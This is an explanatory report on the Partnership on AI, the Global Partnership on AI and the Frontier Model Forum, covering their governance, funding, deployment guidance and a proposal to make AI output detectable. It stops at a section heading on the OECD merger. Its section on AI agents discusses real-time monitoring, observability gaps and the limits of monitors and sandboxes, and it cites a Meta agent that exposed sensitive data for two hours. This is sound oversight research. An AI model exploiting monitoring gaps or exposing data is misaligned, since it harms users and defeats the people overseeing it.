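# The Partnership on AI and the Global Partnership on AI: what they do, how they measure company practice, and whether taking part makes a difference

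## What these bodies are and what they are meant to achieve

The Partnership on AI and the Global Partnership on AI are international organisations that try to improve how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a US nonprofit whose partners include technology companies, campaign groups, universities and news organisations. The Global Partnership on AI (the Global Partnership) is a body of governments that draws on outside experts. It now works with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies best known for comparing its members' policies.

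Both bodies work by persuasion. Their participants talk, publish recommendations and try to get organisations to follow them, but neither body can fine a company, search its files or keep its product off the market. Whether this persuasion changes what companies do, or gives outsiders good reason to trust them, is an empirical question. Answering it requires being clear about what kind of organisations these are and how their work could have an effect.

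### The two partnerships

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society (PAI) in September 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that each company would have a representative on a ten-member board, and that the new nonprofit would carry out research and recommend best practices. PAI's anniversary timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*, lists the same five founders, but its older *Frequently Asked Questions* lists six, including Apple. In 2025, when it welcomed ten new partners, PAI said it had more than 140 partner organisations in 17 countries, and it has since announced five more. Companies such as OpenAI, Apple and JPMorganChase are a minority of the partners listed in PAI's *Annual Report 2025*, which also include the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC and UNICEF.

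The European Union and fourteen countries, including Canada, France, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, founded the Global Partnership in June 2020. It joined forces with the OECD in July 2024 and had 44 member countries at that point. According to the OECD, Malta and Saudi Arabia brought the number to 46 in February 2026. The EU also takes part, but China does not. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* states that a country wanting to join must adhere to the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, show that it already promotes responsible AI, be able to nominate competent experts, and pay €20,000 a year. The existing members then decide by consensus whether to admit it. Companies cannot become members, but some of their staff belong to the community of more than 500 specialists who advise the governments.

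### Who takes part, who decides, what it can enforce

People usually describe both as multistakeholder bodies, meaning organisations in which companies, civil society, researchers and sometimes governments jointly shape the work. At least two of these groups must share in it, since companies alone would form a trade association or something close to one, and governments alone would form an ordinary intergovernmental organisation.

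Beyond that minimum, Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, found wide variation in which groups may take part and in who holds authority over whom. Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, objects to classifying processes as simply multistakeholder or not, because organisers have applied the label to some that are not very open or participatory. It is more useful to ask who takes part in a given body, who decides, and what it can enforce.

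PAI fits the definition fairly well. Many sectors take part, its bylaws require as many nonprofit directors as company directors, and it has no enforcement power. The Global Partnership fits less well. Business leaders, trade unions and civil society groups sit in its plenary, the main working meeting, as observers who may speak, but the member governments make the decisions. In that respect, it is an intergovernmental body that receives multistakeholder advice.

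Unlike a regulator, neither body has enforcement power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US legislative proposals, all under consideration in December 2026, that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would give the government power to block dangerous models. A company that disagrees with PAI can ignore it, but it would have to comply with such a regulator or fight it.

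A formal standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, resembles PAI more closely, since following its standards is usually voluntary too. But national standards organisations vote on each text under fixed procedures, auditors can certify a company against the resulting standard, and a legislature or a large customer can write it into a law or a contract. PAI's recommendations lack these arrangements. A government safety institute does technical work for a state. The Korea AI Safety Institute, for instance, evaluates the risks of AI models and develops ways to reduce them. It is also a PAI partner, so a government institute can be part of PAI even though the two differ in authority.

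### The hard case: the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit founded in 2023 for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, is harder to classify. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: to identify best practices and support standards for safety and security, to advance the science behind them, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. Much of that could also describe PAI, but the Forum concentrates on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It says it does not lobby, unlike most trade associations. In mid-2025 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which except Anthropic are also on PAI's partner list.

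According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a firm that wants to join must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and have review processes that may delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-only group, though an unusually public-minded one. Representatives of the member firms make up its board, and the firms' fees fund it. The Forum may consult outsiders, but they have no seat on the board. Its information-sharing scheme was meant to be a channel between industry, civil society and government, but so far it has also been limited to industry. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement that the member firms signed with each other in March 2025. Six firms with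 the same technical problem may well agree on something more specific than 140 organisations can, but they are also less likely to agree on anything that would cost all six of them money.

A newer plan would move the industry-only model towards enforcement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch their own standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 and without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the companies modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. Stan adds that the body would reportedly write rules on how developers test models before release and report safety incidents, and would decide which outside auditors are qualified.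 Nobody has yet said what it could do to a firm that broke the rules, so the comparison with FINRA is a little generous. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the trade, and its power rests on a federal law that requires nearly all of them to belong to such an organisation.

### Guidance, promises, comparison and checking

Most of what PAI and the Global Partnership publish is guidance, which is not legally binding. In 2023, for example, PAI released guidance on the safe deployment of foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Endorsing guidance, which means publicly supporting it, is easily confused with adopting it, which means changing what the organisation does in order to follow it. A company can endorse guidance without changing anything if it already does what the guidance describes.

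A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The most prominent recent example is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, the White House AI task force and the developers agreed on deadlines. The companies are to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place by the end of December, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. These dates make the promises easier to check. The consequences of missing a deadline, if there are any, are unknown (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from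 major frontier model developers*).

Checking takes two forms. Benchmarking practice means comparing what organisations do, or what they disclose, against a common list of criteria. (In AI, "benchmark" more often means a test of a model.) Assurance means that somebody other than the developer checks whether claims about an AI system or a company are true. Benchmarking can rest entirely on what companies write about themselves, in which case it ranks their descriptions rather than their practice. Assurance would check those descriptions against the facts, but it costs more because an outsider needs access, skill and some independence from the firm, which usually pays for the work.

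### How persuasion could reduce harm

*How We Work* sets out the Partnership on AI's (PAI's) theory of change, which is its account of how it expects its work to produce results. PAI brings together people who would not otherwise meet, produces resources such as tools and recommendations, and publishes reports on progress. It expects this work to contribute to a wider community, a better-informed public, new government policy, and changed practice among its partners and beyond.

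The argument for the Partnership on AI, stated loosely enough to cover the Global Partnership too, is that people from different sectors meet and agree on guidance, which organisations adopt. Their practice can then be disclosed and compared. The comparison is meant to prompt laggards to improve, eventually reducing harm and increasing trust.

The early steps depend on combining different people's knowledge. An engineer knows what is feasible and a civil liberties lawyer knows who tends to get hurt, so a text they write together should be more practical and harder to dismiss than one either wrote alone. In the later steps, companies change because they are under pressure. Once outsiders can compare companies, customers, investors, journalists and the companies' own staff can see which ones are behind, and a firm may change its practices to avoid embarrassment or a new law. This works only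 if someone with influence over the firm reads the comparison.

PAI has recently turned its attention to whether organisations keep their commitments and what results follow. In its anniversary plans, it says that responsible AI at scale requires "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept". The plans include a public Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations share their actions, progress and outcomes, and an annual report on whether those actions produce real-world results. The Hub will rely on what organisations choose to submit, so the value of this evidence will depend a good deal on how far the report's editors can test it.

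Each link needs its own kind of evidence, and for each there is something weaker that people may offer in its place.

| Link | Evidence that would support it | What people may offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| People meet | Records of who took part, including critics and people at risk of harm, and of what their comments changed | A long list of partners |
| They agree on guidance | A published text specific enough for an outsider to tell whether an organisation follows it | Principles that everyone already accepted |
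| Organisations adopt it | A dated change in a policy, product or contract, and reason to think the guidance prompted it | An endorsement, or a practice older than the guidance |
| Practice becomes public and comparable | Answers to the same questions from every organisation, with some outside checking | Self-descriptions in whatever form each company likes |
| Laggards improve | Repeated measurement of the same organisations, alongside similar ones that stayed out | A higher average after weak performers left, or better-written answers |
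| Harm falls and trust rises | Data on harm before and after, and surveys of people outside the programme | Participants' own confidence in it |

Evidence for adoption and improvement is hard to interpret because of selection effects, which are differences between members and non-members that existed before anyone joined. These effects can be strong. The Frontier Model Forum admits only firms that have already published safety guidelines and set up review processes, so a survey would find its members ahead of other firms even if membership had changed nothing. The Global Partnership requires applicants to already promote responsible AI, which would bias a comparison of countries in the same way. A fairer test would follow organisations from before they joined and compare them with others that started from a similar point.

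Comparing members with non-members would also miss influence through governments, which can take up guidance directly. PAI's timeline records that the White House's AI Bill of Rights cited PAI's work on documenting AI systems, and that several US agencies cited its policy work in 2024. If a recommendation passes into a law that binds everyone, members and non-members change together, so the comparison would show no difference even though the body had a large effect. To show this, a researcher would have to go beyond citations and trace the recommendation into the text of a rule, and the rule into conduct.

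Harm is hard to count. The AI Incident Database, which PAI launched in 2020, holds more than 1,000 reports of AI failures, but the number of reports rises when more people use AI and when journalists pay more attention to it, whether or not the systems are getting safer. Surveys can measure trust more easily, but their results are harder to interpret. A well-presented programme can raise trust without reducing harm, and people may then rely on untrustworthy systems. Trust can also fall for a while because a company has begun to disclose its failures honestly.

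## How the Partnership on AI produces guidance

The Partnership on AI has a small staff for the range of things it publishes. Its latest tax filing, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), reports a total of 28 employees for 2024. The staff run the projects, while partners supply committee members, comments on drafts and sometimes co-authors. A board of directors approves the overall direction.

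### Who decides

When PAI began, it recruited six directors from civil society, universities and philanthropy to sit alongside directors from Apple and the five founding companies, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Google and DeepMind share one seat, which rotates between them each year. PAI later announced a plan to expand the board to 18 members within three years, in the Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on board*, and by the end of 2024 it had 19 voting directors. PAI counts 17 of them as independent, but on a US tax return that word mainly concerns a director's pay from the charity and business dealings with it, so an executive of a company that donates to PAI can qualify.

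PAI's directors approve its research and strategic framework but do not decide the findings or recommendations of particular projects. PAI says this keeps them from dictating the results of work that runs against the founding companies' profits. The rule protects projects already under way, but it gives less protection to subjects the board leaves out of the strategy, because staff have no mandate to write about them.

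For most of PAI's history, its board chair has come from a very large technology company. The US newsroom ProPublica republishes PAI's tax data in *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, where Eric Horvitz of Microsoft appears as chair in every filing from 2017 to 2023. Jerremy Holland of Apple followed. In 2026, PAI appointed Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC, as chair, with vice-chairs from the bank Capital One and the AI Equity Lab.

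Below the board are groups that bring partners together by subject. The first working groups, in 2018, covered fairness and accountability, safety-critical AI, labour and the economy, and AI's wider social effects. Steering committees came later, including one on media integrity in 2019 and a policy committee that grew out of a forum PAI held in New York in 2023. A European committee, PAI's first outside the United States, followed in 2025. There is also an enterprise committee for organisations that mostly use AI rather than build it. PAI's annual report describes the subjects and aims of the enterprise and European committees but not their powers, so it is hard to tell whether either could stop a draft. In the same report, a Salesforce executive mentions collaborating within the enterprise committee, but Salesforce is not on the partner list, so a committee seat may not require partnership.

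PAI also set up the SAIGE Council in 2025, a standing group of researchers and other experts who advise PAI on the independence and rigour of its work.

In its account of its governance, PAI does not specify who approves a finished document. Directors stay out of individual projects and no single partner may dictate an outcome, so the staff presumably give final approval. PAI describes no vote among partners like those held by standards organisations. An organisation's presence on the partner list therefore does not show that it agrees with any particular document.

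Joining PAI is fairly easy. An organisation can apply at any time of year and needs the board's approval. A company must then make a charitable contribution every year. PAI's governance statement sets no other conditions, and it does not require partners to follow the guidance or report on their practice. These requirements are much less strict than the Frontier Model Forum's. This makes it easier to include both critics and laggards, but it also means that partnership alone is weak evidence of good conduct.

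### Where the money comes from

In 2025, the Partnership on AI received 53% of its revenue from companies and 47% from philanthropy. It reports that it spent 79% of its budget on programmes, research and policy, 13% on governance and administration, and 8% on fundraising. Dollar amounts come from its tax filings, which run to 2024.

| Year | Revenue ($m) | Spending ($m) | Surplus or deficit ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
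|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | +6.63 | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | +7.26 | 13.89 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | −1.10 | 12.78 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | −0.76 | 12.02 |
| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | −2.46 | 9.56 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | −1.42 | 8.14 |
| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | −1.55 | 6.59 |
| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | +0.65 | 7.24 |

The figures come from ProPublica. At the start, Apple and the five founding companies gave PAI multi-year grants, and it took in far more than it could spend. It then ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, which used up $7.3 million, more than half of its reserves, before returning to surplus in 2024. Contributions made up 93% of revenue that year, and rent brought in another $523,000. Salaries took nearly two thirds of spending.

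The tax return also shows that donors who each gave more than about $700,000 supplied at least 45% of the Partnership on AI's (PAI's) contributions from 2020 to 2024. These donors could be companies or foundations. A US charity can qualify as publicly supported if at least a third of its support comes from the public, and PAI passed this test at 52%. The test counts most donors' gifts only up to 2% of the charity's total support over five years, which was about $700,000 for PAI. PAI reported $15 million in gifts above that cap, out of $33.3 million in contributions.

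PAI accepts its main corporate funding only as general support, so a company cannot earmark the money for a project or receive services in return. This prevents the crudest form of influence, paying for a particular finding. A company can still decline to give the following year, and PAI has to bear that in mind because it gets half its income from companies.

### The deployment guidance, step by step

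PAI first released its guidance on deploying foundation models in 2023, for model providers, the organisations that train such models and distribute them for others to build on. It then asked for public comments, and respondents pointed out that other firms share responsibility for what a model does. In 2024, PAI added guidance for those that adapt a model, host it or build applications with it, with special attention to open models. The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) credits this expansion to the comments. That is some evidence that consultation changed the text, though PAI does not identify there whose comments led to the change.

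A provider uses the guidance through a web page, Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which generates a list of practices from its answers to a few questions. It begins with the type of model:

- **Specialised narrow purpose:** a model for a well-defined task with a lower potential for harm, such as generating music.
- **Advanced narrow and general purpose:** chatbots, image and video generators, code generators and some scientific models. PAI's examples include GPT-4, Claude and Llama.
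- **Paradigm-shifting or frontier:** a general-purpose model that goes significantly beyond the current state of the art.

A provider whose model falls between two types should choose the more capable type. The provider then picks one of four types of release. Under open access, anyone can obtain the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Under restricted access, people can use the model only through a controlled service, such as a website or a programming interface. Under closed development, only the organisation and a few outside testers have access to the model. In a research release, the provider shares a model with limited functions to demonstrate an idea.

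The last question is whether the release is a major update to an existing model. If it is, PAI encourages the provider to go through the relevant practices again. Adding video to a text-only model would count, as would connecting a model to live databases that greatly expand the information it can use.

The frontier category is the hardest to apply. It depends partly on how a model compares with current ones, so a model can drop out of it without changing. One of PAI's signs of a frontier model is that it can execute commands or act directly in the world through a released product, which many ordinary commercial agents did by 2026. On the web page, a single sign is enough to suggest the category, so a literal reading would now include many products, some of them well behind the best.

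Each list has two levels of practices. Baseline practices are "suggested minimum practices to meet the guidance", and recommended practices go beyond that minimum where they apply. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it meets the guidance without following any of the recommended practices.

The list for a frontier model with restricted release has fifteen guidelines spread over research and development, the period before release and the period after it, as well as a group on social impact that applies throughout. The table gives seven of them in shortened form.

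| Subject | Baseline | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Development plans | Before research begins, write a "pre-systems card" covering training data, planned tests and the development team | Write a safety case, an argument that the model is safe enough to develop, and show the card to independent experts |
| Security | Test for weaknesses that could let someone leak or manipulate the model | Reward outsiders who find flaws |
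| Risk management | Set up oversight, such as an independent safety board, with rules on when not to release | Publish information about these arrangements |
| External evaluation | Before release, give outside researchers enough access, computing power and time to test the model | Add other methods, such as panels and focus groups |
| Incidents | Open channels for reporting, and tell regulators and partners about critical incidents | Give anonymised data to shared incident-tracking projects |
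| Retirement | Set criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring a model | Keep watching retired models for leaks and later effects |
| Usage reports | Join efforts to agree on a reporting standard | Publish periodic reports on usage and violations |

A company about to train such a model would first forecast what the model will be able to do and write down how it plans to test it. It would then train smaller versions, test each one for dangerous behaviour and update its forecast as it went. Before a full launch, it would try the model in a limited setting, let outside researchers evaluate it and commission red-teaming, in which people try to make the model fail or cause harm. It would then publish a "key ingredient list", which can include the computing power used, the model's size and design, and the approach to training data. Customers might have to prove their identity and accept limits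 on how much they use the service. After launch, the company would watch for misuse and have a procedure ready for withdrawing the model.

PAI asks much less of developers that release specialised models openly. It drops the pre-systems card and staged development, and has no separate guideline on outside evaluation, incident reporting or retirement. Monitoring after release is only at the recommended level. This is partly because the risk is lower and partly because a developer that has released the weights cannot recall what others have built with them.

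An outsider could check some of these practices more easily than others. A company either has or hasn't written a pre-systems card before research starts, although it only has to submit the card to a regulator where the law requires that. In the lists for specialised models, PAI asks providers to pay the people who label data above their local living wage, which somebody could also check. Other practices depend largely on the developer's own judgement. Outside evaluators should have "sufficient" access, for example. A company may also leave items off the ingredient list where disclosure carries "sufficient risk of harm", and the guidance sets no threshold for that risk.

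The baseline for usage reporting is even weaker. A company can meet it by taking part in discussions about a common standard, without ever publishing a report. PAI acknowledges that some of its baselines are provisional. It describes practices for disclosing plans and reporting incidents as still emerging, and strong third-party auditing as an open challenge.

### Incidents

PAI already had the AI Incident Database before it wrote this guidance. The database gives developers a shared record of past failures, and a team planning a product can look up what went wrong with similar products. But a failure that stays inside a company is unlikely to enter the database unless the company chooses to report it.

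The deployment guidance could partly help with this. Its baseline includes telling regulators and partners about critical incidents, but sharing anonymised data for collective tracking is only recommended, so a developer can meet the baseline without adding to what the rest of the field knows. PAI makes allowance for companies' concerns about privacy and security when they share such data.

### What PAI published in 2025 and 2026

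The Partnership on AI's *Resource Library* has twenty entries dated between mid-September 2025 and early October 2026. They are of several kinds, and few resemble the deployment guidance.

Six are case studies, all about workers. Two describe how IBM and the outsourcing firm EXL gathered employees' views on AI. Three describe how an Italian union, bank workers in Ireland and a union of Pennsylvania state employees won protections, and one covers lessons about seeking workers' input. These case studies can show that a practice is feasible but not how common it is, because PAI picks cases where there is something to report.

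The analyses mostly examine what organisations already do. Examples are a June 2026 study of how AI companies handle suicide and self-harm, and the yearly transparency report on foundation models. Five papers from 2026 concern assurance, and PAI thinks the assurance ecosystem still needs to be built.

PAI labels four of the twenty as recommendations. One of these, from July 2026, covers what companies should disclose about AI. On the same day, PAI published a post arguing that investors need better information on how companies use AI.

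Earlier in 2025, PAI issued two sets of guidance in the stricter sense, one on involving affected people in the development of AI and another on collecting demographic data, which developers need in order to check whether a system discriminates. It also published case studies from supporters of its framework for synthetic media.

PAI aims some of its policy work at governments. It produced a toolkit on AI rules and standards in different places, and it contributed to the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission later approved as meeting the requirements of the AI Act. PAI had intended its deployment guidance to inform that code, so some of its influence may come through regulation.

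### Guidance for AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. The Partnership on AI's *Agents of change* compares a program that suggests restaurants with an agent that books the table. The agent's mistakes could cost a restaurant money or release somebody's personal information, whereas the program's would only produce a bad list.

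Partnership on AI's *AI Agents* brings together three papers on the subject that PAI published in September 2025. Two deal with law and governance. The most practical is *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which thirteen people from several sectors wrote. Three work for PAI, three for OpenAI, Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, and the others for universities, research institutes and civil society groups.

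Their main recommendation is automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anything unusual and either stops it or calls in a person. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, how easily someone could reverse them, and its "affordances", or what its design enables it to do. An agent that summarises articles in a test environment needs little monitoring, while one that makes payments, chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs a lot, with checks before it acts, while it acts and across the whole sequence of steps. The timing matters most when an action is irreversible, because an alarm is of limited use once a transfer has left the bank.

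The paper acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. A badly tuned monitor may also overwhelm its operators with alerts or miss important failures.

PAI returned to the problem on 7 October 2026 with *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, by Madhulika Srikumar, who leads its AI safety work, and Eric Mibuari. Observability is an engineering term for how well people can work out what a system is doing from the records it produces. Three months earlier, Srikumar and Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations had argued for better monitoring in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026), writing that regulators and safety experts assume a monitoring infrastructure that most companies do not have.

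The need for it is growing quickly. The share of agents' tools that take action, such as editing files or making financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

Srikumar and Nguyen illustrate the difficulty of monitoring AI agents with the example of a bank that uses them to take on new clients, checking their identities and credit histories. Recording every step would be impractically expensive, and the records are spread across several companies. Using AI to inspect the activity in real time adds to the expense. A person then has to review whatever the system flags, and needs enough expertise to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one.

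Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to base monitoring on risk and stop basing it on engineering budgets. A firm would keep a useful selection of records and watch high-stakes agents most closely. This can greatly reduce the computing needed. Anthropic, for example, cut the overhead of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky. Srikumar and Nguyen also want the industry to adopt a shared format for agents' records, covering which model and tools an agent used and what data it accessed. The format should include privacy protections from the start, such as limits on who can see the records and for how long.

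One objection to monitoring agents is that companies should instead restrict what they can do, for example by running them in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes cannot spread. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that such limits matter, but reply that they work only against failures somebody has predicted, while monitoring can catch the rest. This is only partly convincing, because sorting agents by risk also requires prediction, and an agent wrongly rated low-risk will get little attention. A company would want tight limits on irreversible actions and monitoring for everything else.

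PAI may be more useful for developing shared formats, which need competitors to agree, than for work a company can do alone, such as sorting its own agents by risk. By PAI's own account, conversations at its 2019 partner meeting inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains a technical standard for recording where images and other media come from. The standard is more exact than a recommendation, but a separate organisation had to write it.

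### The plan for 2027 to 2031

The strategic plan is the board's most important decision about future guidance. In 2026, PAI adopted a new plan to replace the five-year plan of 2021. According to its outline, the new plan focuses on trust in the AI value chain, the series of organisations between the training of a model and the people it affects. It gives particular weight to human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. The outline does not name the plan's five strategic priorities, and PAI scheduled publication of the full text for August 2026.

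The emphasis on the value chain continues a change that began when PAI extended its deployment guidance beyond model providers. This emphasis makes sense because a bank or a hospital often decides how an agent will behave in use, and such organisations far outnumber developers of advanced models. It will also make PAI's work harder to assess. A researcher can read the policies of a dozen large developers, but checking how thousands of their customers apply guidance takes much more effort. PAI's planned Progress Hub would cover only organisations that choose to take part.

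## How the Global Partnership on AI works, before and after it joined the OECD

The Partnership on AI writes mostly for organisations that build or use AI, while the Global Partnership on AI works mostly for governments and affects companies mainly through what those governments do with its work. For its first four years, the Global Partnership relied on unpaid experts and two national centres. Since July 2024, it has run much like any other OECD programme, except that some countries outside the OECD take part on equal terms.

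Canada and France originally proposed a more ambitious body, an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, through which scientists assess climate research for governments. In an outline of the panel, the French government wrote that participating countries would "commit to consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. At the 2019 summit of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, only the United States withheld its support. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), by Andrew Wyckoff, the United States joined in 2020 partly to influence the project and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The project changed its name because the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel.

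The Global Partnership that resulted asked less of its members, who took on no legal obligations under its *Terms of Reference* (2022). Its experts were to work on applying the OECD's AI principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy".

### The first design

Four groups of experts did most of the work, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. According to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, centres in Montreal and Paris supported the groups and organised the experts' annual meeting. The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, while the Paris centre, at the French computing institute Inria, supported the other two.

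Each member government could nominate up to three experts, and other specialists could nominate themselves. All of them served as individuals, without pay, for renewable three-year terms. The Global Partnership's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) puts the number of experts at 150. The group looked more like an academic panel than a negotiation between companies and their critics, since 56% of the experts came from science and 21% from industry, but only 8% from civil society and 2%, or about three people, from trade unions.

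A project went through five steps:

1. The experts and the country next in line for the chair suggested themes for the coming year, and ministers approved them.
2. Each working group proposed projects.
3. A Steering Committee of six government representatives and six experts combined the proposals into a work plan.
4. The Executive Council, where every member government had a seat, approved the plan.
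5. The experts leading each project did the work, sent drafts to the governments for comment, and published the result.

If anyone objected to a decision, the Steering Committee and the Council normally settled it by a two-thirds vote. Governments had less control over the final reports, because the experts alone were responsible for the recommendations, and each report carried a disclaimer identifying whose views it contained. This let the experts write freely, but it also meant a government could welcome a report without agreeing with any of it.

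Members were supposed to share equally the cost of a small secretariat at the OECD, which organised the governments' meetings. The centres relied on their own governments for funding. Canada and France also provided the basic budget for projects, to which other members and outside donors could add money or staff.

For 2024, the experts planned 25 projects, 12 of them new. The new ones needed more than the basic budget, so the experts invited governments to adopt them. One of these, on auditing how AI developers comply with safety codes of conduct, would have directly addressed whether companies keep their promises.

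### A proposal to make AI output detectable

The responsible AI group's project on social media began with recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts a user sees. According to the Global Partnership's project page, the original aim was to find methods that governments could use to safely study these systems' effects. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the project took up the related problem of distinguishing machine-written text from human writing.

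In *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) proposed that legislators require developers to demonstrate a reliable way of recognising a new state-of-the-art foundation model's output before releasing the model. On release, the developer would have to give the public a free tool to detect whether the model had produced all or part of a given text or image.

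Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa led the project. Their 14 co-authors included a member of the Montreal centre's staff and the well-known AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. None of the 16 listed a company affiliation, although a fifth of the Global Partnership's experts came from industry. The responsible AI group agreed to make the report public in July 2023.

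Knott and colleagues described several ways to detect machine-written text and left the choice to the developer. A developer could add a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern that software can find later, or train a program to recognise features typical of such text. It could also log everything the model wrote and search the log for matches, as a plagiarism checker does. The researchers thought the log would work best on text that somebody had paraphrased to hide its origin. But logging requires the company to store what its users generate, which creates a privacy problem, and it cannot cover an open model that other people run on their own computers.

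Knott and colleagues first give practical reasons for the rule. Teachers need to know who wrote an essay, social media companies need to find disinformation campaigns, and police need to counter phishing. Developers would benefit too, because a model trained on its own output can get worse. Knott and colleagues also argue more generally that a reader who takes a machine's text for a person's has been fundamentally misled, and that people have a right to know.

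They cited GPT-2 as evidence that such a rule was feasible. OpenAI released this language model in stages during 2019 while it and outside partners studied the risks. Human judges were poor at spotting the model's writing. Software was about 95% accurate on texts of around 200 words, but its accuracy fell as low as 74% for versions that researchers had customised to a particular subject.

Even 95% accuracy may be too low for some of these uses. Suppose a model wrote 100 of 1,000 student essays, and the detector misjudges 5% of the model's essays and 5% of the students' own. It would correctly flag 95 essays and wrongly flag 45, so about a third of the accused students would be innocent. GPT-2 was also much weaker than the models of 2023, whose writing is harder to tell from a person's.

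The proposal attracted some attention. *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), written by 12 of the proposal's 16 authors, made the argument in an academic journal that October. A month later Inma Martinez, who chaired the experts, wrote in their annual report that some of their work had "been incorporated into Executive Orders and AI directives", but did not name the work, the orders or the directives.

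An effect is most likely to appear in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), which examines the Act's effect on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Article 50 covers the labelling of AI interactions and generated content from August 2026. It requires providers to mark synthetic output so that software can detect it, which is close to what Knott and colleagues wanted. But it does not require providers to have a working detector before release or to offer the public a free one.

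The proposal could have influenced the Act, since it appeared while European lawmakers were still negotiating. But others were promoting similar ideas. Knott and colleagues cite an earlier open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that asked for watermarking, and a Californian law on bots from 2018. Showing that the Global Partnership made the difference would require drafts of the Act or testimony from the negotiators. Without them, its influence is plausible but unproven. The most demanding parts of the proposal did not become law.

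### What went wrong

Knott and colleagues went beyond the practical role that governments had given the experts when they asked for a new law. Wyckoff suggests that confusion about the mission was perhaps the Global Partnership's most basic problem. Many experts had joined expecting to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that policy was a job for officials with a formal mandate, and that the experts should supply technical tools for carrying it out. In Wyckoff's account, this frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD's separate network of experts was producing work that governments wanted, such as a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems.

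Other member governments also thought that Canada and France were in control, because the Montreal and Paris centres oversaw the working groups. Every government did have a vote on the annual work plan, but the two founders paid for most of the work and employed the people who organised it, which probably mattered more than a vote a few times a year.

Funding was unstable partly because of the same design. A government can pay an international organisation fairly easily, but funding another government's research centre is very hard. The founders had also attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Staff turned over frequently, which slowed the early work. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

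Wyckoff previously ran the OECD directorate responsible for its AI work, so he is not a neutral observer. In the article, he presents the merger with the OECD as the solution to all three problems, but he credits the founders with nearly doubling the membership, from 15 to 29, and bringing in countries such as Argentina, Brazil and Senegal.

The closest thing to a defence is the experts' own annual report, written the year before, in which they reported delivering 18 projects in 2023. When US officials asked for a quick analysis of generative AI, the experts organised a special meeting with governments that May, and within days the G7 leaders wanted the Global Partnership's help with their own work on advanced AI. Eighty people from 18 countries attended a workshop in Montreal and rated it nine out of ten on average. But the organisers cancelled its session on climate change for lack of interest,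 although climate was one of the four priorities members had set. Wyckoff's complaint was essentially about whether governments used the results, and the number of projects and the participants' satisfaction are weak evidence that they did.

### How the merger happened

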